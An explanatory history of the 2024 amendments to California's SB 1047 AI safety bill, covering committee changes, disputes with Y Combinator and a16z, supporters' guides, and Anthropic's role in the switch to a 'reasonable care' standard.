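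Wiener's amendments appeared in print on 5 June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June, and the committee's amendments appeared on 20 June. The wording below comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on 5 June, and from the marked-up text attached to the committee's analysis.

| Subject | Before | After | In print | Source of the change in the record |
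|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or "similar or greater performance" | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing | 5 June | Names startups and industry groups; no newsletter |
| Fine-tuned models | Any modified copy was a derivative | No longer a derivative if fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computing | 5 June | Names open-source developers, startups and academics as groups; no newsletter |
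| Fine-tuned models | 25 per cent | 3 × 10^25 operations, adjustable from 2027 | 20 June | Names the committee; only timing connects it to Howard |
| Shutdown | Copies in the possession of "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for open licences | 5 June | Names the open-source community; no newsletter |
| Shutdown | The 5 June wording | Derivatives "controlled by a developer" | 20 June | Names the Chamber of Commerce and the open-source community |
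| Limited duty exemption | Spared qualifying models most duties | Abolished | 20 June | Names the Chamber of Commerce and the committee |
| Outside guidance | "Implement all covered guidance" | "Consider applicable guidance" | 20 June | Timing only |
| Training | "Refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained | Take "other reasonable measures" against such risks | 20 June | Timing only |

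In the last two changes, committee staff removed the guidance rule and the clause that could stop a training run, without explaining why. Ball had objected to both in February. The staff mention no newsletter in their analysis, though they do cite informal sources, including an investment firm's blog post about Llama 3 and a Twitter post about leaked details of GPT-4. They may have read Ball, but nothing in the analysis shows that they had.

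Several of the committee's other changes made the bill stricter. Outside audits, previously optional, became compulsory from 2028. A requirement to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model became a plain prohibition, because staff thought the old wording might only require developers to try. The committee also replaced the test that limited the bill to harms "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Staff wrote that under that test the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The new test excluded only harms from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere, which moved the bill away from the marginal-risk approach Wiener had described in May.

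Critics of the Frontier Model Division got nearly the opposite of what they wanted. The division would be able to change the computing thresholds from 2027, though not the $100 million floor. A new five-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, would supervise the division.

### The $100 million floor

The $100 million figure came from Senator Scott Wiener's office, whose *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* gave it in February as the likely cost of training a model at the threshold. In June it became a condition for coverage. The new definition would therefore exclude a startup that matched a 10^26 model for $20 million, which the old performance test would have covered.

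Wiener announced the change at the town hall, saying "we're not looking to cover startups". He later said he made it because he had committed to not covering them by accident. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, attributed the June changes to "industry group feedback" in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Ball had argued against the performance test in February, and Chau repeated the argument in May. Either might have prompted the amendment, but so might a startup founder who had read the definition and raised the problem with Wiener.

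MultiState did quote a newsletter writer, Mowshowitz, to explain the 25 per cent rule. Under that rule, anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than a quarter of the original computing power took over responsibility for it. The quotation shows that specialists were using newsletters to understand the amendments, but not that newsletters had caused the amendments.

### Howard on releasing and deploying

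On 17 June, the day before the privacy committee's hearing, Howard (2024) argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the bill should regulate the deployment of models rather than their release. Releasing a model means giving other people its weights and code, while deploying it means running it in a system that takes inputs and produces outputs that affect something. Howard printed the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, all small decimal numbers, to make the point that weights do nothing until someone runs them. A law could therefore regulate deployment, including deployment inside a company, without regulating release.

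This would matter most to open-weight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sold access to models running on their own computers, so rules about release would hardly affect them. A company that published weights would have to make the model safe before giving it away, which Howard thought was impossible. He argued that developers can build safeguards into a system, but anyone can fine-tune a published model for a new purpose.

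Howard gave the example of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answers called Taiwan an inseparable part of China and described reports of detention camps in Xinjiang as a lie. After other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of its original training time, its answers called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described the detention of an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. He pointed out that under the 25 per cent rule, Qwen's developers would still have been responsible for what the altered model did.

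Committee staff made the same point with different evidence. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI documentation stating that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data. Staff wrote that it was "not clear" that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything people might do below the fine-tuning threshold.

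The new threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations did not solve this problem. It is 30 per cent of the computing used to train the smallest covered model, so for that model the original developer's responsibility grew. The old and new rules set the same threshold for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27, the new threshold is only 3 per cent of the computing used in training. But fine-tuning on the scale of Howard's example would take about 3 × 10^22 operations on the smallest covered model, a thousandth of the threshold. Staff hoped that the Frontier Model Division would revise the threshold as evidence accumulated.

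Howard was less convincing on what the bill covered. The bill defined an AI model as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". He argued that a base model, which has only learned to predict missing words, does not fit this definition, and that the bill would therefore miss nearly all large models. This reading is strained because the definition uses the word "can", and people do act on the text a base model produces. A court would also hesitate to read a law about the largest models as covering almost none of them.

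After publishing, Howard added a note that the privacy committee had given him "critical information". He now wrote that the problem was a definition error and that the drafters had meant to cover systems. The note is unusually direct evidence of contact between one of these writers and legislative staff. But Howard's main recommendation did not get into the bill. The committee's text of 20 June changed the definition only slightly, and the duties still applied to models and to making them available.

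Howard's proposal had a weakness, which he partly acknowledged. Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards whatever the law says, and a rule about deployment then applies only to that person. If that person is abroad or is planning a massacre, the state's last chance to intervene may have been when the original developer decided to release the model. Howard replied that the same is true of computers and encryption, and that societies have been right not to restrict those in this way.

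### Shutdown

Open-source developers had feared that the bill required a remote "kill switch" for models already on other people's computers. The fear had some basis in the text. Wiener meant a full shutdown to cover only the developer's copies, but the original definition covered copies in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone.

The 5 June version named the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also excluded models supplied under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", a roundabout way of describing an open licence, which anyone can accept without asking. The Chamber of Commerce called this hard to interpret. Committee staff quoted the complaint, mentioned the "constant consternation" of the open-source community, and wrote a shorter definition that covered the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered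 model derivatives controlled by a developer".

### The end of the limited duty exemption

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". The exemption still spared developers most of the bill's duties if they could show that a model had no hazardous capability, and it still had a shortcut for models no more capable than certain existing ones. On 5 June Wiener made the standard a little easier to meet by requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model had no hazardous capability, rather than to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The exemption was removed two weeks later.

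Mowshowitz blamed the exemption's removal on the bill's opponents, who had attacked the provision. Chau wrote that developers would have to either risk a felony by applying for the exemption or face months or years of compliance work. However, developers certified themselves and did not apply to anyone. The exemption was also the first objection in a June letter from a group of think tanks and individuals, R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which Adam Thierer promoted. The group called the exemption a precautionary principle that would require developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused".

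The committee's analysis quotes the Chamber of Commerce but none of these people. The Chamber argued that the bill's training and testing requirements created a catch-22, an argument Senate Judiciary Committee staff had rejected in April. The Assembly staff accepted it and called it confusing that the bill asked for an assessment of a model that did not yet exist, although the June text had made the determination before training optional.

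Their own reason was that the bill treated models above a certain computing threshold as inherently risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset" of them. All developers of covered models would now have to write safety protocols and assess risks.

Mowshowitz was partly right. An opponent's argument helped to remove the exemption, but it came from the Chamber of Commerce, which had complained that the exemption was impossible to use. The committee also wanted a stricter bill, and it responded by imposing the duties on everyone. The change most hurt developers who would one day train a large model that was clearly behind the best. Staff saw that testing every 10^26 model might make no sense in five years, and they expected the Division to raise the threshold by then. The exemption would have let developers make that judgment themselves.

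### Y Combinator, a16z and Wiener's reply

Y Combinator, the startup incubator, entered the fight only after the committee had voted, when the $100 million floor had already been in print for two weeks. More than 140 AI startup founders signed its letter, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Gamestartup's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the letter had "bubbled up" from founders in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech".

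The founders warned that the perjury penalty could put developers in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The warning closely resembles Chau's sentence about incarcerating developers and Ball's February claim about perjury, and the founders may have taken it from either. But the Chamber of Commerce had also warned the privacy committee about criminal liability, and about liability for failing to foresee harmful use, so the resemblance doesn't establish a source.

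The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, ran its own campaign, with an open letter, a podcast and a website. In an interview the firm published, its partner Anjney Midha said startups felt "blindsided". In its introduction to the interview, the firm described the perjury risk more accurately than Y Combinator had, writing that a developer could be jailed for *misrepresenting* a model's capabilities.

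On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that he had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had contacted, and that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024) a few days later. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, and the new text of 3 July kept the $100 million floor, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

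The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August in a fourteen-page letter, accusing Wiener of making claims "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Both sides had misread parts of the bill in their written arguments.

**Jail.** Wiener replied to the claim that developers would go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. He said that perjury does not cover good-faith mistakes or wrong predictions. Ramaswamy conceded that this account of perjury was "generally correct", then made a better argument. A senior officer would have to certify the nature and magnitude of the harms a model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would fail, which nobody can state precisely. He predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates long and nearly useless. This forecast is plausible,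 but it is very different from the claim about jail.

Wiener wrote, without qualification, that the bill did not apply to startups. The bill did not exempt them, but few could reach its thresholds. Ramaswamy noted that several companies in a16z's portfolio had raised well over $100 million, but the bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for one model, not to money raised from investors.

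He also misread the fine-tuning rule. He wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4, exceeded its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. But the rule applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and those three were original models below 10^26. He was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, defined as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Fine-tuning at the threshold would cost around $42 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip.

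Y Combinator had said the shutdown and safety-evaluation requirements could be a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer controlled. Ramaswamy disagreed, because in the new definition of shutdown the word "controlled" qualified only derivatives, not covered models. He overlooked the definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A downloaded copy was therefore a derivative, and the developer had to be able to shut it down only while the developer controlled it.

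Wiener did not answer the other half of Y Combinator's claim, about safety evaluations. A developer still had to use reasonable safeguards to stop a covered model *and its derivatives* from causing a critical harm, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Howard and Ng had explained why this would be difficult for open weights. Ramaswamy did not raise this difficulty in his section on open source either. He objected mostly to an advisory committee, because he thought courts might use its guidelines against open-source developers.

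Y Combinator's founders argued that the bill would encourage companies to leave California, because "non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written". Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Ramaswamy pointed out that the bill did not include this condition, and its definition of a developer did not mention California. Foley & Lardner had assumed some connection to the state, describing the bill as covering developers who train or provide models there. A court would probably have inferred one too, since state laws do not normally govern conduct elsewhere. A company could then have escaped the bill by training elsewhere and keeping its model out of California, but probably not by moving its head office to Texas and continuing to sell to Californians. Wiener was therefore probably right about the bill's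 effect.

Newsletters then brought the a16z letter to more readers. On 13 August Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication founded by Mike Solana of the venture firm Founders Fund, summarised it. The item repeated Ramaswamy's charges that the bill was "troublingly vague" and favoured closed models, and listed the criminal penalties and the kill switch among critics' complaints. It did not compare any of these claims with the bill. Two days later the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved amendments that removed the perjury penalty.

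## 2024, the supporters' guides to SB 1047

From May 2024, writers who supported SB 1047 published guides to it, because properly answering an opponent's one-sentence claim took several paragraphs. Most guides explained what the bill required, listed the objections being made at the time and answered each one, often quoting the text. Mowshowitz's February post, half summary and half reply to Ball, was an early model. The guides took sides, but most named the clause in dispute, so readers could check them against the bill.

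### How the guides worked

Mowshowitz posted a long set of questions and answers on 2 May, after a week of loud objections online. An apparently untrue rumour that the legislature was fast-tracking the bill had prompted many of them. He asked people on Twitter to send him their complaints, and suggested amendments where he thought they had found a real problem. *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024), his condensed version, appeared in the magazine Asterisk.

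Scott Alexander then summarised both for his larger readership in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024). He wrote that he had started out skeptical of the bill, but Mowshowitz had persuaded him that it was "actually a pretty good bill". He divided the objections into dumb and reasonable ones. He also offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California if the bill passed, that Meta would not soon stop publishing weights, and that companies would not report spending a large share of their budgets on compliance.

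Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about four hours on his guide and drew the bill as a flowchart. He supported the bill but listed amendments he wanted. He also listed the beliefs his support depended on, so that readers who did not share them could see where they disagreed with him.

In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047* (2024), Marcus, who wanted a stronger bill, responded to Ng and to an opinion article in The Information, a technology news site. He argued mostly by analogy. Explosives also have peaceful uses, he wrote, but the law still regulates how people make them and who may buy them. Ng had complained that no developer could ensure that nobody would misuse a model. Marcus asked in reply why developers who could not vouch for their products should be exempt. That is a fair question about who should bear the risk, but it does not rebut Ng's technical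 point.

In *Lies and deception* (2024), Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely checked the claims of a16z, one of the bill's opponents, and described how such claims spread to more reputable people. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, attacked the bill in Fortune, and several members of Congress wrote to Newsom against it. Nancy Pelosi cited both approvingly, and OpenAI then cited the politicians' opposition in its letter. Hashim and Lovely pointed out that a16z had invested in Li's company, though that does not establish where she got her argument.

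The most thorough guide, Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), came out on 20 August, the day after the bill's main August amendments appeared in print. It began with a short summary, then went through the bill's text with his paraphrases, and finished with thirty objections, which he labelled "False Claim", "Moot Claim", "Objection" or "Not Really an Objection".

He quoted so much of the bill that readers could catch his mistakes. In the short version, he wrote that the attorney general could fine a developer whose violation led to critical harm. But the penalty clause, which he reproduced further down, did not require critical harm. It covered a violation that caused any death, bodily harm, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

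### The shutdown duty and open weights

From spring until the veto, critics claimed that the bill's shutdown duty would ban open-weight models. In early August, Li argued that the "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community" because developers cannot control a model once they have released it.

By then, supporters had been answering this claim in their guides for three months. In Asterisk, Mowshowitz quoted the spring definition of a full shutdown, which covered copies on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". He argued that the drafters would not have mentioned custody if they had meant every copy in the world. This was a reasonable argument, because courts try to give every phrase in a law some effect. But the definition did not say whose custody it meant, and every computer is in somebody's custody, so it could still be read to cover every copy.

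Alexander quoted the same words in a footnote and admitted that they were "a little ambiguous". He added that Asterisk had asked Senator Wiener's office, which confirmed the narrower meaning. This was good evidence of his intent, but a court would have started with the text.

The June amendments left the gap that a16z's lawyer found, because the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. Li made her kill-switch claim while that version was current. Brookings listed the claim among the four misrepresentations it identified, but conceded that it was "more ambiguous" than the others. The August amendments applied "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well.

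Mowshowitz quoted this final definition in his August guide "because people are misrepresenting it". He wrote that anyone who said open-weight models could not satisfy the requirement was "either misinformed or lying". That was fair to people who repeated the claim after 19 August, but not to Li and a16z, who had written about an earlier version of the bill that lacked the wording that settled the question.

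Hashim and Lovely called Li's claim false, citing Wiener's statement that "the bill has never required" developers to keep control of other people's derivatives. Wiener had written "we believe the bill has never required", and without "we believe" his opinion looks like a fact about the text. Marcus instead told Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that he was sure she had argued in good faith, and asked her to reconsider in light of some apparent inaccuracies.

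The larger worry about open weights came from the duty to use reasonable safeguards, so answering the shutdown claim did not settle it. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Greenblatt, Alexander and Mowshowitz rejected the claim that the bill banned open weights, but they admitted that this duty would make the most dangerous models hard to publish and would probably stop some future releases. They mostly welcomed this. Greenblatt wrote that the bill in effect ruled out publishing models with hazardous capabilities, which he thought reasonable if the bar for "hazardous" was high enough. Alexander asked whether even the most committed opponent of AI safety rules would want such a model in public hands. In August Mowshowitz wrote that companies unable to release a model without negligence should find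 another business model.

### What the guides got right, and what they softened

The guides were right about which models the bill covered. In May, Mowshowitz estimated that every model released by then fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. He thought only one open-weight model, the largest Llama 3, might reach the threshold, but it used well under half that many operations.

The bill's supporters were also right about perjury. Alexander, a psychiatrist, pointed out that he often signed medical leave forms under penalty of perjury and did not go to jail when a diagnosis was wrong. They were also right about the Frontier Model Division, which could not arrest anyone or block a model, although a call to action by Chau's organisation referred to its "police powers".

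On other points the supporters made the bill sound milder than it was. Mowshowitz answered "No" when asked whether it created a new regulatory agency, even though he went on to name the agency it created. He listed the Division's tasks, such as issuing guidance and processing certifications, and added "That's all", although he had said earlier in the same article that developers would have to implement the guidance. He also wrote that developers could "apply" for a limited duty exemption, the same mistake Chau had made when arguing against the bill.

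Hashim and Lovely wrote that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'" of safety, but the California Legislature's April text used a stricter standard, "reasonably exclude the possibility". Neither phrase required proof, so a16z was still wrong to claim that developers had to prove their models could not possibly be misused.

### The defects they conceded

The authors of the guides also found faults in the bill, and the legislature later changed most of the clauses they complained about:

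| Defect | Who raised or conceded it | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| A derivative could receive unlimited further training while the first developer stayed responsible | Mowshowitz, Alexander, Greenblatt | A limit of 25 per cent of the original computing on 5 June, and a fixed limit on 20 June |
| The bill judged a model's danger against a world with no covered models | Mowshowitz | The 5 June text allowed for exempt models; the committee replaced the test on 20 June |
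| The performance test relied on unnamed benchmarks | Greenblatt; Alexander thought it unavoidable | Wiener dropped the test on 5 June |
| Developers had to judge a model too risky before it existed | Alexander | The committee softened the clause on 20 June |
| A phishing email might count as a cyberattack | Alexander | By August a model had to carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it |
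| The bar for hazardous capabilities was too low | Greenblatt | The $500 million figure stayed |

The first two changes closely match what Mowshowitz had proposed. He suggested that a derivative should count as a new model once someone had trained it further with 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original, or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. Wiener adopted the 25 per cent threshold without the cap, which would have mattered only for models originally trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations.

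Mowshowitz also wanted the bill to compare a criminal using a covered model with one who had access only to models already established as safe. The 5 June wording, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in its marked-up text, made that comparison by referring to how hard it would be to cause the harm without "a covered model that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption".

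The resemblance does not show that Mowshowitz was the source. Critics on Twitter had pointed out the problem with derivatives before he wrote about it, and Greenblatt also proposed 25 per cent. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had suggested a similar fix by early May. The centre's political arm co-sponsored the bill, so Wiener could have heard the idea without reading a newsletter.

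The guides missed at least one loophole. The bill's definition of a derivative did not require it to belong to someone other than the original developer. Assembly committee staff noticed that a company could therefore train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware and treat the copy as an exempt derivative. Mowshowitz had told readers that developers of derivatives did not need to do anything, without considering that such a developer might also have built the original model.

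### "Trivial" costs

In May, Mowshowitz wrote that the bill would have "zero or minimal impact" on most of California's AI industry, and that even for the leading laboratories, compliance costs would be trivial compared with computing costs. His claim about most of the industry is sound if he meant direct duties, because the bill would have imposed them on few companies.

The claim about the laboratories was a forecast, and it had less support. Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of a large model. His summary of the bill also included a duty to keep out attackers as capable as the Chinese state, but he didn't estimate what that would cost.

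By August the bill also required a yearly outside audit. Mowshowitz cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81 per cent chance of an audit being available for less than $500,000, and concluded that audits were very unlikely to cost more than 1 per cent of the cost of training compute. At $500,000 each, two audits would cost 1 per cent of a $100 million training run, and a third would take the total above that. Three audits would still be a small expense for a company that trains such models, so the weakness in his estimate hardly matters to the argument.

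A bigger problem was that the May forecast relied on the limited duty exemption, which the Assembly committee abolished in June. Mowshowitz had expected more and more developers to qualify for it, which would make the requirements trivial for them. Greenblatt had thought the bill would depend heavily on the exemption, because the first models above 10^26 operations probably would not be dangerous. After the committee removed it, he added a note to his guide saying that the change raised costs without improving safety. He became less sure that the bill was good, but still thought it probably was. Meanwhile, the $100 million floor had made the guides' reassurances to startups more likely to hold than when they were written.

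Companies and researchers with no duties under the bill could still have lost something if Meta stopped publishing weights. Mowshowitz acknowledged this in August, but thought it would happen only if releasing the weights would have been negligent. A cautious company might also have withheld a harmless model because it could not predict what a court would call reasonable. Neither the guides nor the critics had good evidence about how often that would happen.

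### Reading the text or predicting the officials

Many of the guides' answers depended on officials and judges behaving sensibly. On derivatives, Alexander wrote that a developer would have to trust a judge to say "no, that's stupid". On the missing benchmarks, he advised developers to use common sense, ask the bureaucrats and leave the rest to a judge. He and Mowshowitz reassured developers that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges.

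The August guide contains an example of how easily such a prediction could be mistaken for a reading of the bill. Under the final text, responsibility for a fine-tuned model moved to a developer only if that developer alone used more than a set amount of computing to fine-tune it. Several developers could therefore split the work and each stay below the limit. Mowshowitz called this "a reasonable worry to raise", but he listed it as a "False Claim" because he expected a court to recognize the evasion. He was probably right about the court, but the critics' claim was about what the text allowed, and they had a point.

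Critics replied that a law should be judged by what its words permit, because the people who enforce it will change. Ball had made this argument in February, when he asked who would have discretion over enforcing a vague clause. The rarity of perjury cases can also worry developers, because prosecutors could reserve the charge for people they dislike. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that courts would eventually clarify the bill's vague terms, but argued that the uncertainty would discourage developers in the meantime, when the work mattered most.

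After the August amendments, Ball looked beyond the bill's text to how future officials might act. In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), he called the bill "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy" and asked whether regulators would stop there. The bill's supporters had also made predictions about future officials, but Ball's was pessimistic. He thought the supporters had not met the high burden of proof that such a step required.

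Alexander took the worry about officials more seriously than the other supporters did. He had just reviewed a book by Richard Hanania, who argued that courts had gradually stretched the Civil Rights Act far beyond what its authors wanted. Alexander conceded that SB 1047 could likewise be "excellent or terrible" depending on who interpreted it. He supported it anyway because he thought it was better written than most laws and much clearer than the rules for medicine or aerospace. Greenblatt said he would oppose the bill if he expected courts to reject exemptions for models that developers could show were harmless.

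In his May answers, Mowshowitz called it an excellent exercise to imagine the worst officials enforcing a bill, because it exposes loopholes, but he complained that critics treated the exercise as a forecast. He followed his own advice on derivatives, asking for an amendment even though he presumed that no court would accept an absurd result. Amendments like this could easily supply a missing number or phrase, but they could not settle the meaning of "reasonable", which most of the bill's duties depended on. Mowshowitz said the word ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means".

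## August 2024, "reasonable assurance" becomes "reasonable care"

Until August 2024, SB 1047 required developers of covered models to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. The amendments also removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, which critics had long opposed. Many of the changes followed a letter from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Ball had hoped for a compromise but thought the new text might still make developers liable for disasters they had tried hard to prevent.

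### What the two phrases required

In the California Legislature's text of 5 June, reasonable assurance was the standard for both the limited duty exemption and the safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would either avoid producing a model with a hazardous capability or have safeguards good enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to specify tests and results that would provide the same assurance. After the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption that month, the standard still applied to the protocol and its tests.

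Critics took "reasonable assurance" to mean a guarantee. The phrase does describe a result, a model that is safe enough, and nobody had an accepted way to demonstrate that, especially for a model that strangers could fine-tune. It is also more familiar to accountants than to injury lawyers. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance about a company's accounts claims a high level of confidence, which is a lot to ask of AI developers when their field has no settled tests.

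The June text said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so it did not require a guarantee. The definition did not specify how much certainty a developer needed.

Reasonable care is a standard for conduct. In the California Legislature's final text, the protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The testing procedure had to reflect reasonable care in determining whether the model posed such a risk. A developer that tested sensibly would have met both duties even if it missed a danger that sensible tests would not have revealed.

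Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety's political arm, which was one of the bill's sponsors. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he explained the change to "reasonable care" roughly by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm.

### Negligence and strict liability

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

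- Duty: the defendant owed them a duty of care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- Causation: that failure caused the injury.
- Damage: they suffered a loss that the law compensates.

Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove a breach. A company that demolishes buildings with explosives generally pays for damage to the house next door, even if it took every sensible precaution.

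Courts often decide whether there was a breach by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, *P* is the reduction in probability.

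In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of enabling a $500 million cyberattack. A $2 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.4 per cent, preventing $3 million of harm on average (0.6 per cent of $500 million). That is more than the safeguard costs, so a reasonable developer would install it. If the safeguard cut the chance only to 0.8 per cent, it would prevent $1 million of harm on average, and leaving it out would not be negligent.

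The attack could still happen even if the developer installs the better safeguard and takes every other sensible precaution. Under negligence, the victims would then bear the $500 million loss unless they could recover it from the attacker, while under strict liability the developer would pay. The remaining 0.4 per cent risk amounts to an expected loss of $2 million, so strict liability would discourage the developer from releasing a model it expected to earn less than that.

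Some scholars did want strict liability for AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in early 2024 that the law should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Because a catastrophe could cause more damage than a company could pay for, he also wanted courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. No version of SB 1047 adopted his approach.

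### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol fell short of standards that did not yet exist, even if nobody had been hurt. As evidence, Anthropic cited its own safety policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. Applying the policy to a single product launch had still exposed many ambiguities.

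Anthropic wanted deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

In the letter, Anthropic explained why AI companies should answer for other people's crimes when computer makers do not. A laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but developers can, at least in principle, train an AI system to refuse. Anthropic therefore thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Ball used nearly the same example in August to argue the opposite. He asked readers to imagine a law, passed when the Macintosh came out, that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with their machines. His imaginary law is much stricter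 than SB 1047 was, but the comparison raises the question of whether AI developers can control misuse any better than Apple could. They partly can with closed models, but in 2024 they mostly could not with open-weight models.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original". Anthropic said that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, but that it was "not certain of this". It still disliked the attorney general's broad power to ask for injunctions before any harm, and it thought the new rules for auditors were ambiguous. Many people treated the letter as an endorsement, though Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it criticised SB 1047 more sharply, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates"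 had "plagued" it.

### The amendments of 15 August

This table compares the main changes with Anthropic's July requests. The last two rows are requests that the legislature turned down.

| Subject | Before | After | What Anthropic had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Protocol and tests provide "reasonable assurance" | Developer takes "reasonable care"; courts consider the protocol's quality | Protocol's quality as a factor in judging reasonable care |
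| Civil penalties | Available without harm | Only for harm or an imminent risk to public safety | Action before harm only over missing protocols, false statements or imminent catastrophe |
| Perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Ordinary signed statements to the attorney general | Removal |
| Frontier Model Division | A new state office | Abolished; three of its tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency | Abolition; the agency could only raise the thresholds |
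| Fine-tuned models | New developer responsible from 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, if the computing also cost more than $10 million | $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater |
| Tests | Specific tests described before training | Specific tests recorded before release | Less precision before training |
| Publication | Protocols and audit reports went to the Division | Developers publish redacted copies | A published, redacted protocol |
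| Prices | Uniform public price lists for computing and models | Removed | Removal |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Still required | Removal |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

Anthropic's influence on these changes is better documented than any newsletter's. Calvin later said that Wiener's office and the sponsors had worked with committee staff to adopt "a good fraction" of the company's proposals. Ball and Chau had objected to the perjury clause and the Division months earlier. Anthropic may have picked up their objections from the public debate, but nothing in its letter shows this.

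The legislature weakened the penalties more than Anthropic had asked. The company would have let the state act against a developer that failed to write or publish a protocol, even before any harm occurred. Under the final text, the state could fine that developer only if the failure caused harm or an imminent risk. A reader of Mowshowitz's August guide asked whether this made the publication rules unenforceable, and was told that the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction.

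Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) slightly misreported the removal of the perjury clause, saying that the bill now had only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities. The final text set a specific civil penalty for auditors who lied, but not for developers. Calvin explained that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would apply to developers' statements.

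The $10 million floor for fine-tuning was meant to be permanent, since no agency could change it. At first it would have made little difference, because reaching the computing threshold already cost about $42 million with H100 chips at $2 an hour. The floor would have mattered only if chips fell below about 50 cents an hour or the agency lowered the threshold.

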